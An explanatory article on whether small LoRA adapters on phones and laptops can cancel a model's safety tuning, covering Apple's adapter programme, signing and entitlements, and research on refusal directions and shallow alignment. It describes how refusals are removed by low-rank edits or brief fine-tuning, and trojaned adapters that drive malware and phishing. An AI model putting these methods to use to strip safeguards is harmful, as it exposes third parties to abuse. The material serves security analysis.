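# Swappable LoRA adapters on phones and laptops: can they override safety tuning, and does signing prevent it?

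## What an adapter is, what safety tuning is, and who might swap the file

Some phones and laptops run a language model on their own chips instead of sending each request to a company's servers. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. The device's maker installs one general-purpose base model and a collection of much smaller files, called LoRA adapters, that adjust it for particular jobs, such as summarising email. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021) for much larger models. Apple (2024) adopted it for iPhones, iPads and Macs, where a single model of about 3 billion weights serves many features.

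Makers also train the base model to decline harmful requests. That training changes the same weights that an adapter adjusts, so a person who controls which adapter a device loads may be able to weaken or undo its effect.

### One base model and many small files

Adapters are used mostly because they save storage. Hu and colleagues calculated the storage needed for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that takes up 350 gigabytes. A hundred complete copies, each retrained for a different job, would need about 35 terabytes, while one copy plus a hundred adapters of 35 megabytes each needs about 354 gigabytes. Storage is also limited on phones, though the models are smaller. Apple puts a typical adapter for its on-device model at tens of megabytes, and Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), a security firm's commentary, contrasts that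 with multiple gigabytes for a full model. Adapters also help with working memory, because the phone can keep the base model loaded and swap only the adapter when the user moves from one feature to another.

A model's weights are stored in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and an adapter holds a compact correction for some or all of them. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change one matrix. In its 2024 technical report, Apple gives its on-device model's internal width as 3,072 and says rank 16 is the best compromise between quality and speed. An adapter of that rank can change a square matrix of that width in 16 independent directions, while full retraining could change it in up to 3,072.

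When software loads an adapter, it either adds each correction to the matching matrix or runs the correction alongside the matrix and sums the two outputs. Both methods give the same result. Hu and colleagues replace one adapter with another by subtracting the old correction and adding the new one, which is quick and needs very little extra memory. Trail of Bits compares an adapter to a diff, the list of changes programmers use to turn one version of a file into another, and notes that several adapters can stack on one base model. Stacked corrections add up, so two adapters that each behave well alone can produce a combination that neither maker has tested.

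An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so unloading it restores the original behaviour. Someone who inspected only the base model's file could find it intact even though the model running on the phone behaves quite differently from the one the maker shipped.

### How a small model learns to decline requests

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to continue text of every kind. After that stage, the model does not reliably decline any request. Apple filters unsafe material out of its pre-training text, but avoids filtering too aggressively because later features may have to handle such content. Safety tuning comes afterwards and uses examples or human feedback to train the model to decline harmful requests.

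In supervised fine-tuning, people or larger models write responses to a wide range of requests, and training adjusts the small model's weights until its own responses resemble them. Some of the requests are harmful or manipulative, and these are paired with refusals or cautious answers.

In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two responses to the same request and mark which is better and by how much. Apple's raters also grade each response separately for harmlessness, truthfulness and other qualities. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised version.

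Over 10% of the data in Apple's 2024 training was adversarial or related to safety or sensitive topics. Apple trained the model for safety alongside its other skills rather than in a separate stage. For the next generation of the on-device model, Apple (2025) reports that reinforcement learning updated all of the model's parameters, or weights.

After safety tuning, the weights that produce refusals also produce everything else the model does, so there is no separate safety component. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes this as entanglement and objects to it on practical grounds. A developer who wants to fix one safety fault has to retrain the whole model, and safety tuning tends to reduce performance somewhat on harmless tasks, particularly in small models. Entanglement also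 matters for adapter security, because anything that changes the model's weights can change its safety behavior.

Researchers have to test whether, and how much, a given adapter changes safety behaviour. An adapter for email summaries might leave refusals unchanged, weaken them by accident, or be designed to weaken them. Researchers measure the effect with a fixed list of harmful test requests. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it answers, as judged by a stated evaluator (a person or another model). The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a garbled or useless reply may count as neither. Tamper resistance is how well a base model keeps its safety behaviour when someone trains its weights further or loads changes to them.

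### Safety in the weights and safety in a filter

A guardrail is a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. It is often a smaller language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and the system blocks any text it labels unsafe. Apple runs guardrail models on both the input and the output of its features.

A separate guardrail has its own weights, so an adapter that changes the assistant's behaviour leaves the guardrail untouched. The filter may then still block a harmful request that gets past the altered model. An attacker can also defeat the filter without changing the assistant, by getting round it, switching it off or phrasing things so that it misses them. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a guardrail as large as the base model doubles the computation. That is a serious burden on a phone and pushes makers towards smaller and often weaker filters.

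Their own proposal falls between the two. A small side network reads the base model's internal signals and proposes different scores for each possible next word. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, mixes the two sets of scores:

final scores = λ × (base model's scores) + (1 − λ) × (side network's scores)

At λ = 1 the base model runs alone, and lower values add more of the safety training. When a safety classifier adjusted λ for each request, the score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, improved by 93%, and the model kept 98% of its performance on a general conversation test. Because the safety training is in a separate side network, developers can update it on its own, but anyone who controls λ or deletes the side network can run the base model, which never had this training.

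### Substituting, adding and removing

Substitution replaces the adapter the system expects with a different file. Any safety training in the old adapter is lost, even if the new file is harmless. Apple includes safety data when it trains adapters for individual features. For example, it trained its summarisation adapter to handle malicious questions hidden in the text to be summarised. Apple found that this adapter did not amplify sensitive content in over 99% of targeted adversarial examples, but that result does not apply to a substitute adapter.

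Addition means loading an adapter where the base model would otherwise have run alone, or stacking one adapter on top of another. The frozen base weights still hold the original safety tuning, but the model computes with the sum of those weights and the adapter's changes, and the changes may outweigh the safety tuning.

Removing an adapter requires no new file or training. How much safety is lost depends on where the maker put the safety training. Apple aims to give the base model a baseline level of safety so that each feature need not repeat the full process. In that design, removing a feature's adapter should remove only the extra safety training it contains. *Disentangled Safety Adapters* and *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describe designs that rely more on the removable part. The second paper compares several small add-ons for carrying safety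 training on devices and favours soft prompts, which are short strings of learned numbers placed before the user's text. In its tests, soft prompts outperformed LoRA adapters and added less than 1% to memory use. Signing the file that contains the safety training does not protect against its removal unless the system also refuses to run without it.

### The owner, the developer and the outsider

The device owner has the machine, its passcode and usually administrator rights. An owner might want blunter answers, fiction that the stock model declines to write, a research platform, or help with something illegal. The first three uses harm hardly anyone, but the last harms third parties, and an owner who wants it is the person the safety tuning was meant to restrain. On many machines, particularly laptops, owners can instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and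 modify. Where they can, a swapped adapter adds to the danger only to the extent that the built-in model offers something the open one lacks.

An app developer can reach the device through software that the owner chooses to install. Most developers who train an adapter want a better product. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the guide to its toolkit for outside developers, lists a specific style, format or policy among the reasons to train one. Some developers will want fewer refusals, for example in a crime-writing or medical app, and others will reduce refusals without noticing. The guide leaves safety evaluation of adapters to the developers who train them. A dishonest developer could ship an adapter designed to mislead people. In all these cases the risk falls on the app's users, who may not know that the app includes an adapter.

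The outside attacker starts without the device or any access to it, and has to get a file loaded through someone else. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, describes one route in its guidance *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. Popular server software can download adapters and apply them to a model already in service. The guidance adds that running models on devices creates more openings for attack, through compromised manufacturing and flaws in the operating system or firmware.

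Such an attacker seldom cares about refusals themselves. *The Philosophers Stone*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium, studies trojaned adapters, whose harmful behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. In its two case studies, a compromised model with access to tools used malware to control a system and launched a spear-phishing attack, which uses a deceptive message tailored to its target. The altered adapters did their advertised job at least as well as before, which helps to attract downloads. None of the three defences the paper tested was entirely effective. The victim here is the device owner, so the owner and the maker want the same thing from a check on the file. Their interests differ when the owner is the one swapping adapters.

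### What a check on the file can mean

Several mechanisms go by the loose name of protection, and they establish different things.

- A signature is a cryptographic proof that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It carries no information about how a model will behave once the file is loaded.
- An integrity check is any test, at start-up or at loading, that a file is the one the system expects. It may rely on a signature, or on comparison with a stored digital fingerprint.
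- A compatibility identifier is a label that ties an adapter to one version of the base model. Each adapter for Apple's on-device model fits a single model version, because a correction computed for one set of weights is meaningless on another. The label prevents malfunctions and proves nothing about who made the file.
- An entitlement is a permission, granted by Apple and bound into an app's signature, to use a restricted system feature. Apple requires one before a developer may deploy an app with a custom adapter, though not for training an adapter or testing it locally. The toolkit behind these adapters stops at version 26 of Apple's operating systems and does not work with version 27.

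The first question is whether an adapter can override the safety tuning of its base model. The second is whether, if it can, checks on the file constrain any of the people who might load one. The answer to the second depends on more than how hard a signature is to forge. A developer with a valid key can sign an adapter that stops the model from refusing requests, and the signature will be genuine. An owner with enough control of the machine may be able to change the software that does the checking. An attacker with neither the key nor control of the machine is in a much weaker position, and signing is most clearly useful against this kind of attacker.

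## How phones and laptops load adapters, according to their makers

Apple has twice changed who may supply adapters for its on-device model. In 2024 it trained them itself, for its own features. In 2025 it let app developers train adapters for version 26 of its operating systems, but they needed Apple's permission to deploy them. In 2026 it ended support for developers' adapters as of version 27. Each change affected who could alter the model by an official route and who would have to defeat the system's protections to do so.

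### From rank 16 to rank 32

Apple's 2024 design combined one model of about 3 billion weights with rank-16 adapters of tens of megabytes each. The operating system swapped the adapters while the device was running. In 2025, Apple gave outside developers direct access to the model through the Foundation Models framework, a set of programming tools for using it in their apps.

The 2025 model is about the same size, but Apple (2025) compressed most of its weights to 2 bits each, so each stored weight takes one of only four values. At 2 bits each, 3 billion weights take up roughly 750 megabytes, compared with about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits. Compression this heavy lowers quality somewhat, so Apple trained low-rank adapters on additional data to recover it. Apple reports slight losses on some standard tests and minor gains on others.

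A recovery adapter corrects errors that compression introduced into the base model, rather than performing a particular task for the user. It uses the same arithmetic as an adapter for summaries. The general-purpose model in version 26 therefore consists of compressed weights plus an adapter, and anyone who altered that adapter could affect every feature that relies on it. It is unclear from Apple's overview whether a feature's own adapter runs on top of the recovery adapter or replaces it.

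Apple kept using adapters for individual features. One adapter is for Visual Intelligence, which can create a calendar event from a photo of a flyer. Apple tested this feature separately from the base model, using flyers photographed in many settings and from many angles.

Apple released a toolkit that lets outside developers produce rank-32 adapters. Doubling an adapter's rank doubles the count of numbers in the file, if the adapter covers the same matrices. Apple says each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, roughly a fifth of the estimated 750 megabytes for the compressed base model.

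Apple recommended adapters only for advanced uses. It advised developers to first try better prompts or give the model tools, such as a database it can search. Its main reason was that developers have to train a new adapter for each new version of the base model.

### Safety training inside Apple's own adapters

Apple says that when it added languages to its 2025 models, it first trained the base model on safety in many languages. It then extended the work to "feature-specific adapters that integrate safety alignment data" and gave its guardrail models more training data in particular languages.

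Part of a feature's safety training is therefore stored in its adapter and is lost if the adapter file is missing. Apple gives no figure for how much of a feature's safety comes from the adapter, and the loss could be slight for one feature and serious for another.

When an adapter is missing, the software might disable the feature, in which case nobody receives an unsafe answer, or run it on the base model, with less safety training than Apple tested. Apple's overview does not specify which of these happens in its own features.

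The guardrails may depend on an adapter too. Apple writes that it expanded the guardrail models "while maintaining a multilingual adapter", which suggests that at least one of them also consists of a base model and an adapter. If so, someone able to replace system files could weaken that guardrail model in the same way they could weaken the assistant. Apple does not explain in this brief remark how the guardrail model loads its adapter or what happens without it.

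Unlike someone who tampers with Apple's files, an app developer who loads a custom adapter removes nothing from Apple's features. The developer's app starts from the general-purpose model and never had the adapters for those features, such as the one for summaries. It therefore lacks the extra safety training that Apple builds into those adapters, and the developer has to supply a substitute.

The harm from an adapter that weakens safety tuning also depends on what the base model can do. Apple describes the 3-billion-weight model as suited to summaries, extraction, short dialogue and creative text, and says it was not designed as a chatbot for general world knowledge. An adapter that stopped such a model from refusing would not by itself give it expert knowledge it lacked. The model could still produce abuse, deceptive messages or bad advice, which need little expertise.

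### Training and testing an adapter for version 26

A developer first downloads the toolkit, which Apple restricts to members of its developer programme who accept the toolkit's terms. It contains sample training code, tools for packaging the trained adapter, and the files for one specific version of the base model. Training runs on a Mac with Apple silicon and at least 32 gigabytes of memory, or on a Linux machine with graphics processors, so an individual with either machine could train an adapter at home.

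The developer then prepared pairs of prompts and responses showing the desired behaviour. Apple roughly estimates that a basic task needs 100 to 1,000 examples and a complex one 5,000 or more. These figures are for teaching new skills, and Apple does not estimate how many examples would weaken the model's refusals. The data format has special fields for improving safety, so a developer could include safety training in the adapter, as Apple does.

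Besides the adapter, the developer could train a matching draft model, a smaller model that predicts the next few words so that the main model can check them in one pass. This technique, called speculative decoding, generates answers faster.

Apple tells developers to measure the quality of a trained adapter with their own tests, because each adapter has its own purpose, and adds one sentence on safety: "Be sure to also evaluate your adapter for AI safety." In the guide, Apple doesn't provide a standard set of harmful requests, set a minimum refusal rate, or ask developers to submit their results. A careful developer would compare refusals before and after training, but developers can finish every technical step in the guide without doing so.

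Developers needed no entitlement for any of this, including local tests on a device. Those tests required a physical device because Apple's simulator does not run adapters, according to *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (Crosley, 2026), a developer's guide that quotes Apple's documentation at length. To run them, developers pointed the app directly at an adapter file on the machine. Apple told developers to remove such files before publishing.

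Individuals can accept Apple's developer agreement on their own behalf, so a device owner can also be a developer. The entitlement requirement exempted private experiments, so such an owner could train an adapter and run it with Apple's real base model without asking Apple to approve the adapter. The programme's terms still applied.

### Export, delivery and loading

After testing, the developer exported the adapter as a package that Apple's framework could read. Apple allowed developers to customise the training code but told them not to change the export code, because the package has to match the system model exactly and an altered format could stop the adapter from loading. Even a correctly formatted package could contain an adapter that behaves badly.

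Apple told developers to keep adapters out of the main app, which would otherwise become too large to install. The app instead downloaded the one adapter that fitted the device, through a system service called Background Assets. Crosley describes three hosting arrangements:

- Apple hosts the file and the operating system manages the download.
- The developer hosts the file and the operating system manages the download.
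- The developer hosts the file and the app manages the download itself.

If the developer hosts the adapter file, an outside attacker who breaks into the developer's server might be able to replace it, unless a later check catches the change. If Apple hosts the file, that server is no longer involved, but an attacker could still go after the developer's account or the computer where the developer trained the adapter.

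Before downloading a package, the app used the framework to check whether the adapter was compatible with the device. It could also delete obsolete adapters from earlier model versions. It then requested the adapter by name, and the system downloaded a compatible copy if the device had none. If the package included a draft model, the app had the system prepare it for use. Finally, the app created a version of the system model with the adapter attached and opened a session with it.

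The main condition for loading an adapter was compatibility. Apple warned that an app would get an error on a device without a compatible adapter, so a feature should fail instead of silently using the base model, unless its developer chose to catch the error and use the base model anyway. Crosley calls the compatibility test in Apple's sample code the only documented runtime check and advises readers to treat its inner workings as unknown. Neither his account nor Apple's training guide describes a signature on the adapter package itself, so it is unclear whether the download service or the operating system verifies one.

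Apple limited each app to preparing a draft model three times a day on every platform except macOS, to protect processing power that all apps share. This limit would not affect a harmful adapter without a draft model.

The call that attached an adapter also accepted a guardrail setting. The adapter changed the model, while Apple's filters stayed in the framework around it.

### What the entitlement covers

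According to Apple's *Entitlements* reference page, when a developer signs an app, Apple's tools combine the permissions it requests with information from the developer's account. Changing these permissions afterwards would invalidate the signature.

The permission for adapters was a single yes-or-no value. Apple's definition, quoted by Crosley, says it indicates whether the app can enable custom adapters. It did not include a fingerprint of an approved adapter or a list of permitted behaviours. The developer account's holder had to request the permission before release, so Apple could refuse a developer and knew whom to pursue if something went wrong.

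The device could receive the adapter after installing the app, and the developer had to replace the adapter whenever Apple changed the base model. The app's signature does not cover a separate package that arrives later, unless the signed app or the system checks that package. The documented entitlement would therefore have made it harder for an unapproved app to use adapters, but would not have shown Apple or the user how an approved app's next adapter behaved.

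### Duties in the developer agreement

Apple also regulated adapters by contract. The October 2025 version of its developer agreement defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the framework's model for a purpose that the acceptable-use requirements permit (Apple, 2025). A developer who trained an adapter for a forbidden purpose would be outside those terms even if the file loaded.

*Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, from Law Insider's online library of contract wording, reproduces terms under which developers agree to follow the acceptable-use requirements, maintain "reasonable guardrails" that support them, and keep their adapters compatible with the current release of the model. The clause gives Apple grounds to act against a plainly reckless app, but because it doesn't define "reasonable", it offers little help to a developer who wants to know how many refusals an adapter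 may remove.

That wording may have changed. AppleMagazine reported that the agreement's 2026 revision moved its AI terms into their own subsection and updated the requirements for the framework.

Other terms in the current agreement apply to adapters indirectly. Developers may use Background Assets only for apps they distribute through the App Store or TestFlight, Apple's service for trial versions. The downloaded files must comply with the agreement, including the app review guidelines. Apple also forbids malicious code and any other internal component that could damage its products or other people's systems. An adapter that made an app's assistant install malware would probably break that rule.

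Contract terms work best against developers who could be penalized for breaking them, such as a company that depends on the App Store and whose app Apple can reject. The terms matter less to an owner who experiments in private, and an outside attacker who replaces someone else's file has probably never agreed to them.

### The end of developers' adapters in version 27

In 2026, a developer whose apps used custom adapters asked in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* whether there would be a new toolkit for OS 27. The reply was: "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." The person who replied promised to update Apple's toolkit page, which now describes version 26.0.0 as the last release.

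Apple's reference documentation is consistent with that reply. The page for *SystemLanguageModel*, the on-device model, covers every system version from 26.0 onwards but no longer lists a way to create the model with an adapter. Developers can still choose a version Apple has specialised for tagging content. The only entitlement Apple lists under the Foundation Models heading is for Private Cloud Compute, its server system. The missing documentation does not prove that the underlying code has gone, but a developer could hardly build a product on an undocumented feature.

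Support may have been incomplete even before version 27. Apple's March newsletter, *Hello Developer* (2026), announced that version 26.4 would bring an updated model, and Apple lists 26.0 to 26.3 and 26.4 as separate model versions. Crosley quotes a promise of a new toolkit for every model update. Yet Apple's table of toolkits has only one full release for all of version 26, numbered 26.0.0. The table does not show whether adapters from that toolkit still worked after the update or developers had no matching toolkit from 26.4 onwards.

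The August 2026 copy of the developer agreement still defines adapters in the same words as before. Apple may have kept the definition for apps on devices that still run version 26. On version 27, developers could not meet the earlier requirement to keep an adapter compatible with the current model, because Apple offers no toolkit for training an adapter for that version.

Apple ended support for developers' adapters but may still use its own. Its overview of the 2026 models describes two that run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights, like its predecessors. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It keeps the full set in the device's storage and loads selected groups of weights, known as experts, into working memory depending on the prompt.

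Loading experts resembles swapping adapters because different requests use different weights, but the experts are parts of the same model. A small component of that model selects them, and Apple sets how many weights are active for each use. A system can therefore specialise its behaviour at runtime without loading a file from an outside developer. It still has to protect the stored weights, because a changed expert could alter the model's answers just as a changed adapter could.

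The overview mentions adapters only for a server-based image model, where they support particular kinds of photo editing. For safety, Apple lists training in many languages, guardrail models for specific languages and tests by native speakers, but does not repeat its 2025 statement about safety data in feature adapters. Apple may have moved that training into the base model, or the shorter 2026 account may leave it out. Apple promised more detail in a technical report for summer 2026. Outsiders can also look for adapter files in macOS 27.

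### Bringing a whole model instead

Developers who want different behaviour on version 27 can use a different model. Apple's *Foundation Models*, the framework's main reference page, describes how an app can run an open-source model on the device after the developer exports it with Core AI, another Apple tool. The app uses the same kind of session for that model as for Apple's.

This route leaves the safety tuning of Apple's model intact because the app does not modify that model, but the replacement may not have comparable safety tuning. A developer could choose an open model with strong refusals, one with none, or one whose refusals somebody has already removed. The exported model might also include an adapter's effects without a separate adapter file for a device to inspect, because software can permanently merge an adapter into a base model.

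An app on version 27 has no supported way to load a custom adapter into Apple's model, but it can include another model that behaves however the developer wants. For users, the end of developers' adapters is therefore a smaller change than it seems, and Apple's signing and review of apps matter more than any rule about adapters.

### Other makers and open runtimes

Microsoft has its own small model for Windows, Phi Silica, and Google offers Gemini Nano on Android and in Chrome. Each company sets its own conditions for who may supply an adapter and what its software checks, so Apple's entitlement and the end of its adapter programme are not evidence of what Microsoft or Google require.

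Open runtimes such as llama.cpp and MLX run models on a person's own machine, and their source code is public. Someone who controls both the runtime and an open-weight model can choose the adapter and remove any check that would block it. If they leave the check on, it could still protect them from a file that an outsider has altered.

The table compares the routes on Apple's systems. "Undocumented" means that the Apple overview or reference page for that route gives no answer.

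| Route | Who supplies the adapter | What Apple requires or checks | Who evaluates safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own features, version 26 | Apple | Undocumented | Apple, for the base model and each feature |
| Developer's adapter in training or local testing, version 26 | A member of the developer programme | Acceptance of the toolkit's terms; no entitlement | The developer |
| Developer's adapter in a released app, version 26 | The app's developer | An entitlement for the app and a match with the base-model version; signature on the adapter undocumented | The developer |
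| Developer's adapter, version 27 | Nobody, because Apple ended support | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Apple's own on-device features, version 27 | Undocumented | Undocumented | Apple |
| Open-source model exported with Core AI, version 27 | The developer supplies a whole model | Undocumented | Undocumented |

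## Why a small adapter can cancel safety tuning: the mathematics

The developer adapters in version 26 of Apple's systems took up about a fifth as much storage as the compressed base model. An adapter's size is a poor guide to its effect. A low-rank adapter can change a model's calculations in only a few directions, but by any amount along those directions. Research since 2024 suggests that refusals depend heavily on a small number of directions.

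### The update and its size

Each weight matrix W in a language model takes in a list of numbers, x, and produces another list, Wx. An adapter changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the base model's matrix, with d rows and k columns.
- A has r rows and k columns, and condenses the k input numbers into r numbers.
- B has d rows and r columns, and expands those r numbers into d corrections, one for each output.
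- r is the rank.
- α (alpha) is a constant, chosen by the adapter's maker, that sets the strength of the correction.
- W′ is the matrix the model uses while the adapter is loaded.

The whole correction passes through only r numbers, so the rank limits how many directions it can change. Hu and colleagues start training with B set to zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B. Dividing α by r reduces the need to readjust the training settings when the rank changes.

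The weight matrix W contains d × k numbers, while an adapter of rank r contains r × (d + k). A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 32, A and B have 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, about 3% of the original.

Even a rank-1 adapter can be enough to teach a model a task. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries by adapting two kinds of weight matrix, and accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

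Hu and colleagues also compared the size of a rank-4 correction with that of the matrix it modified, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The correction's norm was 6.91 and the matrix's was 61.95. But in the few directions where the correction acted, the original matrix's norm was only 0.32, so the correction was more than 20 times as strong there. They concluded that adapters can amplify features that the base model has learned but does not emphasise. At rank 64 the factor was only about 2, so a higher rank does not necessarily mean a stronger effect in each direction.

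### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an invented matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

Given the input (1, 1), it produces 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, or (3, 4). Suppose the first output carries the content of an answer, the second is a warning signal, and this imaginary model refuses whenever the signal is above 1. The signal here is 4, so the model refuses the request.

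Now load an adapter of rank 1 with α = 1, where B is the column (0, 1) and A is the row (−1, −3). Their product is

BA = [[0, 0], [−1, −3]]

Adding it to W gives [[2, 1], [0, 0]], which turns (1, 1) into (3, 0). The first output is unchanged, but the second is now zero for every input, so the imaginary model never refuses anything.

This example illustrates the algebra and is not a procedure for a real model. In a real model, no single output is labelled as a warning, and thousands of numbers pass through dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them (steps whose output is not proportional to the input).

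### Refusal as a direction

A language model processing text keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each word or word fragment. Each layer takes this list, the internal state, as input and adds to it. A direction is a pattern across the numbers, and the state can contain more or less of that pattern. If a model refuses only when its state contains enough of one pattern, preventing the layers from adding that pattern will stop the refusals. Removing one direction from a matrix's output takes a rank-1 change to that matrix, as in the worked example. Removing five takes a change of rank 5 at most, well within the capacity of a rank-16 or rank-32 adapter.

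Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a pattern in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They calculated the difference between each model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this difference, the models answered many harmful requests they had refused. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, including, in one case, a request to list the benefits of yoga.

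The paper also proves that erasing the direction from the state is equivalent to a rank-1 change to every matrix that writes to the state. This change did little damage to other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, fell more, from 61.8% to 59.5%.

An ordinary adapter might not be able to make exactly the same change, because the edit covers matrices throughout the model, including the table that converts words into numbers, and many adapters modify only some of these. The choice of matrices might therefore be an obstacle, but rank is not. Even so, training may find a different change that has the same effect.

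Refusals depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, as well as the weights. The edited Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of harmful test requests without its system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. Anyone who controls the whole model can leave the system prompt out, but an app developer or outside attacker who controls only the adapter may not be able to.

Arditi and colleagues described their result as more an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. They also said that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and that the finding might not apply to other models.

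### More than one direction

Later work found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of directions that controlled refusal, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

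Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles to each other do not always work independently. Removing one direction from an early layer weakened the other in later layers, because the steps between those layers are nonlinear. The team still found several directions that passed a stricter test of independence and each affected refusal. In the smallest Gemma model, removing four of these together prevented more refusals than removing the original single direction, and removing more brought diminishing gains.

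Refusals also differ by type. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Most of the directions were clearly distinct. When the team removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests of the kinds unrelated to safety. Yet adding any one of the 11 directions raised refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

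These findings show that refusal has more than one direction, but most of the low-rank argument still holds. Five directions are very few compared with the thousands of dimensions in a model's internal state. For safety refusals in particular, Joad and colleagues found that removing one direction was still very effective.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a harder objection in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They looked for directions in the weights that served only safety, using five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion weights. They retrained the models on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two. Changes along the directions that the original safety training had altered most had unusually large effects, but they strengthened both mathematical skill and harmful behaviour. Removing those directions from the weight change produced by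 training on the mixture reduced both.

If safety has no region of its own in the weights, a defender cannot protect it by keeping adapters out of one region. The result gives little reassurance about attackers, because the harmful training still made the models more harmful. It is also compatible with the findings on refusal directions, since the internal states for harmful and harmless requests can overlap in most respects and still differ on average along a few directions. The objection is not settled, however. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) estimated safety-related directions in a similar way and used them to repair harmful adapters for two small models, with little loss of usefulness.

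A refusal also requires the model to recognise harm. *Minionese* (2026) found that the main refusal direction from English also worked in many other languages. In the group of languages where safety failed (Tier 4), the direction barely separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The study attributes this failure to poor recognition of harm, not to a misplaced refusal direction. An adapter could therefore weaken refusals by making the model worse at recognising harm or by breaking the link between recognition and refusal.

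Turning a direction in the internal state into a working adapter is harder than the toy example suggests. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) examined 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Most came from ordinary training, but Paul calculated ten directly from differences in the model's internal state. With these ten, the model could not write coherent text at any strength he tried, and an automatic judge marked some of the repetitive nonsense as unsafe. Separately, Paul found that the directions in which trained adapters changed the weights barely matched the directions that distinguished the resulting internal states. He attributes the mismatch to the many nonlinear steps between a weight and its effect.

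His experiment covers one model and one way of building adapters, and Arditi and colleagues' edits left their models coherent. Still, his result is a reason to use the low-rank argument to explain why a small adapter can cancel safety tuning, and to use experiments to estimate how often trained adapters do.

### The first few words of an answer

A second line of research looks at which part of an answer safety tuning affects. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, Princeton and Google DeepMind, 2024) compared chat models with the same models before safety tuning. Given harmful requests, the two versions differed mostly in the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of their answers. The safety-tuned Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

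The opening of an answer largely determined whether the rest was harmful. Before safety tuning, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers made the same model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%, because ordinary text that starts this way rarely goes on to help. Conversely, when they made safety-tuned models begin a harmful answer, the models often continued it.

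Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training process. People who write example refusals almost never start with a harmful passage and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for continuing one.

Further training can therefore undo much of a model's safety tuning by changing the first few words of its responses. After a few weight updates on harmful examples, the attack success rate of the Llama-2 chat model rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first tokens of its responses. The experiment tested fine-tuning in general, not adapters specifically.

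A model with shallow refusals can keep writing a harmful answer even when its internal state contains information that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart from the model's internal state as the answer grew longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers reinserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Qi and colleagues made refusals more durable by training on answers that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals, which suggests that shallowness results from common training methods and can be avoided.

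### Testing the base model alone

A safety test of W does not guarantee how W + (α/r)BA will behave. In the worked example, the base model refuses the input (1, 1) but answers it once the adapter is loaded.

The test is still informative when the adapter is weak enough. For a single matrix, the change in output cannot exceed the strength of the correction multiplied by the size of the input. The rank and file size don't indicate that strength, because multiplying every number in B by 100 makes the correction 100 times stronger without changing either.

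Even if the limit for each matrix were known, it would be hard to derive one for the whole model. A nonlinear step may wipe out a small change or enlarge it. The model also chooses each word based on the ones before it, so a slight shift in the word scores can replace "I" with "Sure" at the start of an answer and change the rest of it.

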